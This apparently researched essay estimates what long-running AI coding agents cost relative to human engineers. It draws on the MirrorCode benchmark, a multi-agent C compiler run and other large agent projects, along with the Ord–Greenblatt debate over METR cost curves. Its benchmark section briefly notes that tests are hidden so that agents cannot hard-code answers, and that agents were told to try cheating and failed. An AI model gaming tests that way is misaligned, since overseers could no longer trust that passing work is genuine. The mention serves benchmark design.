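GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks that OpenAI released in 2025, handles failure differently. Its simplest cost measure compares the model's bill with the expert's pay and ignores review. A more realistic one assumes that an expert reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch if the work isn't good enough:

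*expected cost = model cost + review cost + (1 − w) × human cost*

Here *w* is the chance that the work is acceptable. Suppose an agent attempts the 80-hour task without checkpoints for $500, and reviewing the result takes eight hours, or $1,200. With a 25% chance of success, the expected cost is $10,700 if an engineer redoes failed work, slightly less than the $12,000 for using the engineer from the start. If attempts were independent, repeating them until one passed review would cost (500 + 1,200)/0.25, or $6,800, on average. The tokens alone would cost $2,000.

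Reviewing every attempt also means a buyer should give up sooner. When tokens were the only cost, another attempt was worth paying for if its chance of success was above about 4%. Eight hours of review per attempt raises that threshold to 14%. In the earlier example of retries, the agent always solved a third of tasks, never solved another third and had an even chance on the rest. Its chance of success on the next attempt was 17% after one failure and 10% after two, so the buyer should stop after two attempts instead of four. Automatic tests that reject bad attempts before a person reviews them would lower the threshold.

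### The total for the running example

With checkpoints, the agent uses $660 of tokens for the 80-hour task. Ten hours of watching and stepping in, roughly what the October intervention rates suggest, costs $1,500. Eight hours of final review costs $1,200. The total is about $3,360, or 28% of the engineer's $12,000 cost, and supervision and review account for four-fifths of the total.

| Hours of supervision and review | Total cost | Share of the human price |
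|---|---|---|
| 4 | $1,260 | 11% |
| 18 | $3,360 | 28% |
| 40 | $6,660 | 56% |
| 60 | $9,660 | 81% |
| 76 | $12,060 | 100% |

The agent stops being cheaper at about 76 hours of supervision, which is nearly as long as an engineer would have taken to do the project. Supervision could take that long if the engineer has to reconstruct the agent's reasoning before trusting any of its work. On orderly software work with good tests, reaching 76 hours would take more than four times the supervision assumed here.

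Several other assumptions matter less. Four extra hours of writing specifications would raise the total to $3,960. If tokens cost $1,800, as OpenAI's internal spending suggests for a 48-hour run, the total would be $4,500, or 38% of the human price. Using a senior engineer at $250 an hour would raise the total to $5,160, and the agent would then lose its cost advantage at 45 hours of supervision. If one engineer watched four runs at once in the same ten hours, watching would cost $375 per run and the total for each run would fall to about $2,235. The comparison also slightly favors the human engineer, because a colleague would normally review that engineer's code too.

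The agent's cost advantage on longer tasks depends on how supervision grows. If token use, monitoring time and review time all grow in proportion to task length, the agent costs 28% as much as a human at any length. Review time is the most likely to grow faster, because a reviewer has to check how the pieces of a project affect one another, and the number of possible interactions rises roughly with the square of the number of pieces. If review time grew with the square of task length while everything else stayed proportional, the agent would cost 38% as much as a human on a 160-hour task and 58% as much on a 320-hour task. The two would cost the same at about 656 hours, or 16 working weeks. Dividing the project into parts with clear boundaries and their own tests would raise that break-even length, because a reviewer could check most parts separately.

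## Checking the estimate against runs that lasted days or weeks

The estimates of $660 in tokens for an 80-hour project, and $3,360 in total with supervision and review, are based on arithmetic and data from much shorter tasks. A few agents have now worked on software projects at least that large, and their bills are known. These runs test the token estimate quite well and the failure estimate less well. They provide little evidence about supervision, because the people who ran them mostly didn't report their own hours.

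### The MirrorCode benchmark

The best controlled evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI and METR launched in June 2026. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* lists 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and cryptography software.

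Each program comes with hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent's version must print exactly what the original prints. An agent that could see every test might store the right answers in a table, so Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. The agent has no internet access, and its version is scored on a separate machine that doesn't have the original program. Epoch AI also instructed agents to cheat, and none succeeded.

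The simple harness gives the agent a command line, a text editor, compaction, and a tool that scores the current code against the visible tests without ending the run. The agent can use this tool to check its progress at almost no cost.

For the original paper, Epoch AI and METR allowed each attempt a billion tokens, except on the large programs, and set no time limit. The current leaderboard allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. Each model attempts the 15 medium and large programs three times in each of two programming languages, for a total of 90 attempts. The running example uses about 714 million tokens, so the leaderboard allows an agent about 14 times as many.

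The human times are the weakest part of the benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast recorded before the launch, MirrorCode's lead author, Tom Adamczewski, said the times were guesses and the team had no data on them. He guessed that an experienced engineer without AI would need several weeks to rebuild one target, a converter for the text format Markdown with about 16,000 lines of C, and called the guess extremely speculative.

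### Rebuilding a 16,000-line toolkit for $251

In MirrorCode's best-known run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit biologists use to work with evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI and METR estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

At $150 an hour, two weeks of an engineer's work costs $12,000 and 17 weeks costs $102,000, so the agent's $251 bill was between 0.2% and 2% of what an engineer would cost. The engineer would be cheaper only if the work took less than an hour and 40 minutes, and even the low estimate of two weeks is nearly 50 times that.

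The run did not quite solve the task by MirrorCode's standard. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one that involved editing dates attached to a tree, which most buyers would accept. Other runs also had low costs. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, the paper reports that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 each time.

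The running example allows $500 for 80 hours of human work, or $6.25 an hour. The agent cost $3.14 per hour of human work if gotree represents two weeks of work, and 37 cents if it represents 17 weeks. The estimated token bill was therefore 2 to 17 times too high for this kind of work. The estimated number of tokens looks about right for harder programs. Before the launch, Adamczewski said that the best systems were using hundreds of millions of tokens, or about a billion, on the hardest targets.

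The half-life formula fits this result poorly. Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. With a 12-hour half-life and no checkpoints, an 80-hour task would need about 100 attempts, which at $251 each would cost $25,500. Opus 4.7 was stronger, but its horizon would have to be several times as long as Opus 4.6's to make repeated near-perfect results likely. One explanation is that gotree takes a person much less than 80 hours. Another is that the scoring tool let the agent catch its mistakes early, in which case the checkpoint formula applies and failures add only a few percent to the cost. Both may be true, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

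MirrorCode also gives some evidence on whether an agent can keep working well after dozens of compactions. Adamczewski found that agents could carry on for many times the length of their context window, and he thought this was because they could always use the tests to measure their progress. An agent that forgets why it wrote a function can run the tests to check whether it still works.

Nobody supervised the gotree run. A company relying on the result would want someone to brief the agent, briefly check its progress and read the code. Adding the cost of the 18 hours of supervision and review from the previous section brings the total to about $2,950, which is 25% of the low human estimate and 3% of the high one.

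### The 19-day run

One attempt at one of the largest programs in MirrorCode lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI mentions this run to show that MirrorCode allows far more spending per task than older benchmarks, many of which stop at $1 to $10. Epoch AI does not say in that passage whether the agent produced a working program.

A failed run would lose the equivalent of about 17 hours of an engineer's pay. Epoch AI believes that the most complex programs would take an engineer months. Two months is about 350 working hours, or $52,000 in pay, so one attempt by the agent cost about 5% as much as the engineer would. Three attempts would cost about 15% as much.

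The run was slow, though. It took 19 days, or 456 hours of continuous work, compared with the 350 hours a person would spend at a desk in two months. Agents usually work faster than people, but this one's only speed advantage was that it could work at night. The cost per hour was also low, at $5.70 compared with $18 for gotree.

### What the failures cost

When MirrorCode launched, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI thinks the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. The paper reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. Agents struggled most with ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email.

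Success depended heavily on program size. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, and The Decoder reports that none solved any of the large ones. But this seems to conflict with the paper, which Clark quotes as listing pkl, Apple's 61,000-line configuration language, among the programs that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt. The paper may count near-perfect runs as successes, as Epoch AI does with gotree. Only ten of the 25 programs are small, so the 17 with a perfect run must include at least seven medium or large ones.

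No model had a perfect run on a third of the programs. Retrying most of these would have wasted money. Before the launch, Adamczewski's best guess was that a larger token budget would get the models through every program of up to about 100,000 lines, though he was very unsure. At launch, the models still hadn't gotten through eight of the programs in that range.

Suppose a company has a batch of two-week jobs. It gives each one a single $251 attempt and hires an engineer to redo the failures from scratch. With a 56% success rate, the average cost is

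*$251 + 0.44 × $12,000 = $5,531*

That is 46% of the human price. Tokens account for less than a twentieth of it, and nearly all the money goes to engineers who redo failed work. The Decoder notes that models usually pass at least 90% of the tests even when they fail a task, so engineers may be able to repair the work instead. If a repair takes a quarter of the time of a fresh start, the average falls to about $1,570, or 13% of the human price. But the last few failures can be the hardest to fix, particularly if they result from how the agent organized the whole program. The 56% success rate also includes small programs, so agents would probably fail more often on real two-week jobs.

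A single attempt that used the leaderboard's full budget of ten billion tokens would cost about $6,900, much more than $251, at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices and with the running example's mix of new, cached and output tokens. That is over half the engineer's price for a two-week job, so two such failures would cost more than the engineer. For a two-month job, it is 13% of the engineer's price. A buyer should set the cap according to the size of the job, since the leaderboard's limit is meant to test what a model can do and is much too high for ordinary work.

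Newer models have not always been cheaper on these tasks. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 for the same work, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

### How much MirrorCode resembles ordinary work

Almost everything about MirrorCode suits an agent. The agent can check the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do, so nobody has to write a specification or resolve disagreements about what the customer wanted. Most software projects start with neither a working original nor a thousand tests.

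A reader who commented on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) argued that the targets are mostly collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can write them one at a time. If that is right, a MirrorCode task resembles a bundle of short tasks, and METR wouldn't count it as long in the sense that matters for failure rates. Epoch AI replied that the agent has to design the whole program's structure, since it has no source code to translate piece by piece. The criticism seems fair for a toolkit like gotree, whose 40 commands may be largely independent, but it is less convincing for an interpreter or a configuration language, where a mistake in the core can affect every feature.

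In a discussion of the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a commenter who appears to work at METR wrote that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out less representative than those in METR's existing suite. The MirrorCode tasks may still fairly represent the best case, in which checking costs almost nothing.

The models have probably also seen the original programs in training, because all of the public targets are open source. Epoch AI tested for memorization and found that agents succeeded on several programs that showed no sign of it and failed on some that did, so memorization can't explain most of the results. It may still have lowered the inference cost, since an agent that partly remembers a design will try fewer wrong ones.

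### A C compiler for $20,000

The best-documented long run outside a benchmark produced a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote it from scratch in Rust. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost about $20,000 at API prices. The project took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

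The compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. It also compiles the databases SQLite, Postgres and Redis, according to a blog summary of the project (sahilds1, 2026). It lacks a component for 16-bit x86 code, one of several limitations that Carlini tried and failed to fix. Adamczewski had the impression that Carlini stopped the run more or less on instinct, when progress had stalled and the agents were introducing bugs while trying to make the compiled programs faster. More tokens might have improved the compiler very little after that point.

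Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). Lattner also thought that AI was automating implementation, which made design and stewardship more important. He thought rewriting and translating existing software was becoming a natural job for AI. Writing a C compiler is close to that kind of job, because C has a published standard and many people have written compilers for it.

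Nobody has timed a person on the same project. Twenty thousand dollars pays for 133 hours of an engineer's work, or a little over three weeks, and it seems very unlikely that one engineer could write a compiler able to build Linux in that time. MirrorCode guesses that a person would need 2 to 17 weeks to write the 16,000 lines of gotree. At that rate, the compiler's 100,000 lines would take roughly 12 to 106 weeks and cost $75,000 to $640,000. The agents' bill was between 3% and 27% of that. This estimate of the human cost may be too high because agents may write more code than a person would to do the same thing, or too low because a compiler is probably harder per line than a toolkit like gotree.

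The compiler cost 20 cents a line, about 13 times what gotree cost per line of the original program. Carlini used an older model on a harder task, with a team of agents instead of one. Coordinating the agents could account for much of the difference. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) explains that they worked in parallel on one shared repository and had to coordinate their changes. The run also continued until it stalled, so the average includes whatever the agents spent at the end while making little progress.

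The "almost" in InfoQ's headline matters because the $20,000 leaves out Carlini's labor. Nobody corrected the agents' code as they wrote it, but Carlini had to design the harness, the tests and the feedback that guided them. If that took two weeks, it would add $12,000 at the engineer's rate and bring the total to $32,000, or between 5% and 43% of the human price. A second project could reuse much of the harness but would need its own tests.

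### Larger groups of agents

Some projects have used far more tokens, and the cost of having people do the same work is very hard to estimate for them. In 2026, the programmer Peter Steinberger ran about 100 agents for 30 days, using 603 billion tokens at a cost of $1.3 million. Without a surcharge for faster output, the bill would have been about $300,000, or 50 cents per million tokens. That is slightly below the running example's average of about 70 cents, which is reasonable if the agents mostly re-read cached text.

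An engineer's month costs about $26,000 at $150 an hour. Each of Steinberger's agents cost $13,000 for the month, so the group had to do the work of 50 engineers to match the cost of human labor. At standard speed, each agent would have cost $3,000, and the group would have had to do the work of only 12 engineers. If the agents had been as productive per token as the running example assumes, they would have done the work of about 390 engineers. Even with the surcharge, they could therefore have wasted seven-eighths of their tokens and still cost no more than human labor.

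But nobody can read that much code. A person supervising 100 agents for eight hours a day would have less than five minutes a day for each. The amount of output people could check and use probably limited how much of it was useful, and adding agents would not have raised that limit.

A smaller team used almost as many tokens over a longer period. In October 2026, a programmer described using agents to decompile a first-person shooter, or turn the finished game back into readable code (summarized in SnipVote's *500B tokens later*, 2026). Three agents did the work and a fourth reviewed it. In three months, they used about 500 billion tokens and decompiled roughly 80% of the game, which by then could start, show its menu and load maps.

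At Steinberger's standard rate, 500 billion tokens cost $250,000, and at the running example's rate with GPT-6.2 Astra they cost about $350,000. The programmer may have paid much less, since the agents ran in Claude Code and Codex, which many people use through subscriptions. An employer paying list price would spend about as much as one year of an engineer's time costs. If one person would need two years to get as far, the agents cost 40% to 56% as much as that person, and if five years, 16% to 22%. The remaining work could also be the hardest part of the project.

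The harness originally compacted the context when it was 90% full, but the programmer lowered the threshold to 42% because old decompiled functions were misleading the agents. Earlier compaction saves money, and it seems to have improved the work here too, though that may not hold for tasks in which old text stays accurate for longer.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, had agents write a web browser in about a week. They produced more than a million lines, ten times as many as in the C compiler. That doesn't justify pricing the browser at ten times the compiler, because most of a browser's value is in displaying ordinary websites correctly. A short program that does this is worth more than a long one that gets many sites wrong. A human team might also have used existing libraries for much of the browser.

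Counting finished features gives a better denominator. *What a User Story Actually Costs in a Dark Code Factory* (Martin, 2026) describes an application built between March and July 2026 with 861,601 lines of code and 696 user stories, which are short descriptions of something a user needs to do. If each story would take an engineer a day, the human labor would cost about $835,000. Martin's own time would cost at most about $130,000, assuming full-time work for all five months. That is 16% of the human labor cost before adding tokens, and the share doubles if a typical story takes half a day. On a project this long, directing the agents is a real expense regardless of token prices.

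The daily cost per agent varied less than the total bills did. The 19-day MirrorCode run cost $137 a day, and gotree cost the equivalent of $430 a day. The compiler cost about $90 per agent per day, and Steinberger's group cost $100 at standard speed or $430 with the surcharge. AI took eleven days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means turning it into a form that a computer can check. At these daily rates, that would cost roughly $1,000 to $4,800 for each agent running at once. Even 100 agents would cost at most about $480,000, enough to pay one specialist for a year and a half. Mathematicians had expected a formalization to take a group of people years, so the agents were probably cheaper unless there were several hundred of them.

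### The runs side by side

The table compares the runs that have a known bill or token count. The fourth column shows how many hours of an engineer's time the cost of each run would buy at $150 an hour. The human estimates for gotree come from Epoch AI and METR, and the others are the rough figures worked out above.

| Run | Duration | Token bill | Human hours for the same money | Estimated human hours | Cost ratio | Outcome |
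|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree, one agent | 14 hours | $251 | 1.7 | 80–680 | 0.002–0.02 | Passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests |
| Large MirrorCode program, one agent | 19 days | $2,600 | 17 | 350 | 0.05 | Unclear |
| C compiler, 16 agents | 2 weeks | $20,000 | 133 | 500–4,250 | 0.03–0.27 | Builds Linux, with parts missing |
| Game decompilation, 4 agents | 3 months | $250,000–350,000 for 500 billion tokens, at list prices | 1,700–2,300 | 4,200–10,400 | 0.16–0.56 | About 80% finished |
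| Steinberger's 100 agents | 30 days | $1.3 million for 603 billion tokens | 8,700 | – | – | No human estimate to compare |

Every ratio that can be estimated is below 1, but some would hold up under much larger errors in the human estimate than others. The estimate for gotree would have to be 50 times too high to reverse the result, while the low estimate would have to be only about four times too high for the compiler and about twice too high for the decompiled game. The agents may well have been cheaper in all of these cases, but for the largest projects that conclusion depends on a guess about human time that nobody is likely to test.

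The table also leaves out the human work that went into the agent runs. For gotree, 18 hours of supervision would cost over ten times as much as the tokens. For the compiler, 18 hours would add only 14% to the token cost, though Carlini's preparation probably took longer than that.

### Why published runs may be cheaper than typical ones

Developers choose which demonstrations to publish, so they can leave out failed projects. If Anthropic had abandoned three similar projects that each cost as much as its compiler, the cost per success would be $80,000, slightly more than the low estimate of the human price and 13% of the high one. There is no evidence that it did, but the published bill wouldn't show it. MirrorCode has much less of this problem because Epoch AI reports the success rate over every attempt, though its $251 headline figure comes from one of the better attempts.

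Ready-made tests probably lower the cost of these runs more than anything else. MirrorCode's tests come partly from the original programs' own test suites, and a compiler's author can check it by compiling existing software and seeing whether it runs. A company that wants a new program has to pay someone to write the tests. If writing them took an engineer 40 hours, it would add $6,000 to the $251 for gotree. The total would be 52% of the price of a two-week human project and 6% of the price of a 17-week one. Human engineers need tests too, so only part of the $6,000 should count as a cost of using the agent.

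The products already existed in some form, and anyone can download a C compiler or gotree for free. The human price in the table is the cost of repeating the work, which can be far more than anybody would pay for the result. This doesn't affect the comparison between agents and people, but it means a low ratio doesn't prove that the run was worth its cost.

These runs probably also make agents look more expensive than they need to be, because Carlini works at Anthropic and Steinberger at OpenAI, and neither was spending as an ordinary customer would. A developer running its own model doesn't pay the provider's margin, so its employees have less reason to stop a stalled agent or turn off a fast mode that quadruples the bill. Running Steinberger's agents at standard speed would have saved a customer $1 million in a month.

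## Whether agents cost more relative to humans as tasks get longer

The long runs with a usable estimate of the human labor required all cost less than people probably would have, but they can't show whether agents' cost advantage is growing or shrinking. If each new model can complete longer tasks only at a larger fraction of the human cost, the best agents will eventually cost more than people on the hardest work they can do. Two analyses of METR's data disagree about whether this is happening.

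### Ord's hourly cost

Ord raised the question in December 2025. Over the seven years of METR's trend, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they wrote per task about 100,000-fold in number. Efficiency gains had offset some of that growth, but Ord found very few people asking how much.

Ord calculates a model's hourly cost by dividing the cost of running it on a task as long as its 50% time horizon by the number of hours the task takes a human. A model that uses $20 of tokens on a task that takes a human two hours costs $10 an hour, however fast it works. The cost ratio is the hourly cost divided by an engineer's hourly wage, or about 8% for this model if the engineer earns $120 an hour.

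METR's total spending on each model is a poor guide to hourly cost because METR is trying to find the best a model can do, so it keeps paying until performance stops improving, and sometimes long after. Ord instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that shows the time horizon each agent reaches at each level of spending per task. Both axes are logarithmic. The agents' curves climb steeply and then flatten, while the human line keeps rising.

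On each agent's curve, Ord marked the point with the lowest hourly cost and called it the sweet spot. Up to that point, 1% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and beyond it by less. Ord also marked a saturation point, where the curve is a tenth as steep as at the sweet spot, so 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by about 1%. Ord admits that this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. METR (2026) calls the ratio of these percentage changes an elasticity, which is 1 at the sweet spot and 0.1 at the saturation point.

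| Agent | Where on its curve | Hourly cost | Share of $120 wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 | Start of its final plateau | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | Two-hour tasks | $120 | 100% |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 | 33% |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 | 290% |

Where a curve flattens, cost rises much faster than task length. On these figures, GPT-5 needed about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon, o3 cost about $525 on a task that an engineer would do for $180, and it failed half the time.

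Ord found that models with longer horizons had higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending was driving part of METR's trend. If so, the lag in practical use that Ord predicts would keep growing.

Ord also listed several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord did not fit a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because the agent held back its answer until its budget had almost run out, which makes the plateau hard to locate. METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the particularly expensive o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a quarter as much as estimated, its hourly cost would fall from $350 to about $88, below the engineer's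 wage. A later METR chart, measured in tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which supports Ord's suspicion.

### Bigger tasks or a bigger share of the human price

An agent can cost more to run because its tasks are larger or because it spends more to do the same amount of human work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that only the second is a reason to worry that agents will become uneconomical. The table gives a hypothetical example with an engineer paid $120 an hour.

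| | Task at the model's horizon | Human price | Agent's bill | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 2 hours | $240 | $12 | 5% |
| Newer model, same share of the human price | 8 hours | $960 | $48 | 5% |
| Newer model, larger share of the human price | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

If the newer model costs $48, the bill has quadrupled but the agent is as cheap relative to the engineer as before, and later models could repeat the improvement indefinitely. If it costs $480, the improvement can't be repeated for long, because another step of the same kind would bring the bill for a 32-hour task to $19,200, five times the engineer's $3,840.

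Ord's hourly cost reflects this distinction. It stays at $6 an hour when the newer model costs $48 and rises to $60 an hour when that model costs $480. The disagreement is therefore about what recent models have done. Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 came mostly from doing bigger tasks at the same share of the human price, with exceptions such as the advances behind gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Greenblatt's charts used made-up data to illustrate the idea, so they don't show that the suspicion was right.

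In a reply to the post, Ord noted that the early part of some METR curves is even better than Greenblatt assumed, with the horizon growing as the fifth power of spending or faster. But at small token budgets, the older o1 reached longer horizons than o3 or GPT-5.

Ord also observed that a newer model can cost more per hour at its saturation point than an older one, even if it outperforms the older model at every budget. For example, an older model might level off at one-hour tasks for $10, while a newer one does those for $5 but levels off at four-hour tasks for $80, or $20 an hour. A rising saturation cost may therefore mean only that buyers have gained an expensive option they don't have to use. Ord made the same claim about sweet spots, but it can't be true of them. The sweet spot is the lowest hourly cost on the curve, so if the newer model is cheaper at every task length, its sweet spot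 must be cheaper too.

Greenblatt's most damaging point was that METR made the curves by letting an agent run with a large budget and then working out how it would have scored if stopped earlier. An agent that expects to have $100 might spend $60 investigating before it writes any code. That run would appear on the chart as a failure at $50, even if the agent could have finished for $20 when told to be economical. Ord agreed that the curves do not show the best an agent could achieve at each price.

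### What individual attempts cost

A longer reply to Ord, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, used METR's records of individual attempts instead of the chart. Its author estimated the cost of each attempt from its token count and divided that by the human cost of the same task in METR's data. For each model, the author then took the median cost ratio across tasks that the model had completed and that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its 50% horizon.

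For current frontier models, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost was about 3%, and it showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Using a narrower or wider range of task lengths did not change that. Among successful attempts by the same model, the ratio fell as tasks got longer. The author did not conclude from this that agents are more efficient on long tasks, because agents may succeed only on the long tasks that happen to be cheap.

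The reply also estimated how much slower the trend would have been if buyers had refused to pay more than a fixed share of the human price. At each task length, its author multiplied the model's chance of success by the chance that a successful attempt fits within the cap:

*chance of an affordable success = chance of success × chance that a success is affordable*

The affordable horizon is the longest task length at which the model's success rate, multiplied by the share of its successes that fit within the cap, is at least 50%. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks at some length and 80% of those successes fit within the cap, the product is 48%, so the affordable horizon is slightly shorter than that length.

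The affordable horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months since 2024, whether spending is uncapped or capped at a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of what a human would cost. At Ord's wage, the tightest cap allows only $3.75 for each hour the task would take a human. At 80% reliability, the doubling times were 2.8 to 3.1 months.

This bears on Ord's prediction that the gap between what agents can do and what is worth paying for will widen. A cap shortens the horizon, but if horizons double every three months, a buyer whose cap halves the horizon is only about three months behind. Even if the uncapped horizon doubled every 3.0 months and the capped one every 3.3, the ratio between them would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 over two years, while both horizons would grow more than a hundredfold.

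### Why the budget exaggerates the cost

The two analyses differ so much partly because Ord divides a budget by a time horizon, but the agent spends that budget on tasks of many different lengths. Suppose an agent always uses $1 of tokens per hour of human work, and it reaches a 50% horizon of two hours partly because it succeeds at some eight-hour tasks. Those successes count only if the budget per task is at least $8. On METR's chart, the agent therefore seems to need $8 to reach a two-hour horizon, or $4 per hour of human work, although it spends only $1.

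GPT-5 shows the same effect in real data. Its successful attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the improvement came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours, which raised its horizon from about two hours towards three and a half. In effect, the calculation divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

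According to the reply, this method gave hourly costs of $5 to $59 across models, which were 9 to 64 times the median for successful tasks near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create an apparent trend even if the true ratio stayed the same.

But the budget still matters to someone paying for failures, because an agent that can't solve a task may use up the whole budget before stopping. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on a 90-minute task, and an attempt costs $1.29 when it succeeds and the full $10 when it fails, a buyer pays an average of $11.29 per success. That is almost nine times the cost of the median successful attempt, but only about 6% of the $180 that an engineer would charge. Ord's higher estimate for GPT-5, $240 for a two-hour task, depends on the doubtful o1 prices as well as on the use of the budget.

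Ord commented on a draft of the reply but may not have accepted its conclusion. In an earlier discussion, Ord had said the chart was enough to raise the question and illustrate an answer, but not to settle it.

### How well the 3% estimate holds up

Counting only successful attempts understates what agents cost. When the author included failures as a check, the cost ratio still showed no upward trend, although the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive. If failures cost as much as successes and half of attempts fail independently, a 3% ratio per attempt becomes 6% per success. As the section on retries explains, the ratio would be higher if attempts at the same task tend to fail together, and much higher on tasks far beyond the horizon.

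The prices are also rough estimates. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for most runs, so the reply's author multiplied that total by the average of each model's input and output prices. This method assumes that half the tokens are input and half are output, and it ignores the discount for cached text. The author compared the results with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks and found them reasonably close.

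This method could be badly wrong for a multi-week run. One attempt at the running example uses about 714 million tokens, nearly all of them cached text. The example's prices are $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, for a simple average of $17.50. At that average, the attempt would cost about $12,500, compared with the example's estimate of $500. If METR's totals include re-read text, the reply therefore overstates the cost of long runs, and the true trend could be more favorable to agents than it reports. It understates the cost if the totals leave that text out.

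The price source adds a smaller error. The prices come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many models. It listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. For a few models with no listed price, the author used another source or a similar model's price. METR also ran different models in different harnesses, which makes their costs harder to compare. But these errors could hide a real trend only if they made newer models look cheaper by larger and larger factors.

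A larger omission is the human time spent on supervision and review, which in the running example costs 22.5% of the engineer's price, several times the agent's token bill. Including it would raise a 6% ratio to 28.5%. METR's records of attempts contain no evidence on whether the supervision and review share would stay the same on longer tasks.

There were also few long tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, the reply's selection method would use only tasks of about 9.5 to 15.5 hours. The median of a handful of successes could easily be off by a factor of two, so it could miss a slow rise in costs, though probably not the tenfold jump in the expensive case of the example above.

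### Where newer models' gains come from

If newer models solve more only when given more tokens, benchmark progress partly reflects higher spending. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving several generations of models the same large token budgets. The study ran three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on five benchmarks of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and also used data from an overlapping set of models on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

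In the main experiment, each model made ten attempts per task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were correct. It could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or started repeating itself. McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from one generation of models to the next into reach, efficiency and reliability. A model reached a task if it solved it in at least two attempts. Efficiency was the number of output tokens it needed for the tasks it reached, and reliability was how often it solved them.

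| Change in newer models | Benchmarks with a clear improvement, out of six |
|---|---|
| They reached more tasks | 6 |
| They solved reached tasks more reliably | 5 |
| They used fewer output tokens on reached tasks | 4 |

Efficiency improved most in cybersecurity and medicine, and less but still clearly on the two software benchmarks. It did not clearly change on the mathematics and expert-knowledge benchmarks. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens and hide some of the improvement, but the results were similar when the comparison included only tasks that every model could solve. McFadyen and colleagues concluded that progress came mainly from models solving harder tasks and solving tasks more reliably.

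Under a shared token limit, newer models solved tasks that older ones couldn't, so higher token limits can't explain all of the progress. This supports, but doesn't prove, Greenblatt's view that models have mostly been doing bigger tasks. The newer models' advantage was often largest at high token limits, so buyers have to spend more to get some of the extra ability. The study can't show how the ratio of AI cost to human cost changed, because it measures tokens rather than dollars and gives no price for human labor on the tasks.

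Extra spending helps more on some kinds of work than others. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software tasks, raising the token limit from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points to the average success rate. On FrontierMath, raising it from one million to ten million added nearly 12 points, although the sample had only 12 problems. For software tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro, most buyers could set a limit well below 30 million tokens and lose very little.

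Failed attempts can also end before they use the whole budget. With feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 31% of attempts ended because another model detected that the agent had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row, and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. That check could save a buyer a good deal of money on tasks the agent can't solve. It worked less well on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where 39% of failed attempts used their entire budget even with feedback.

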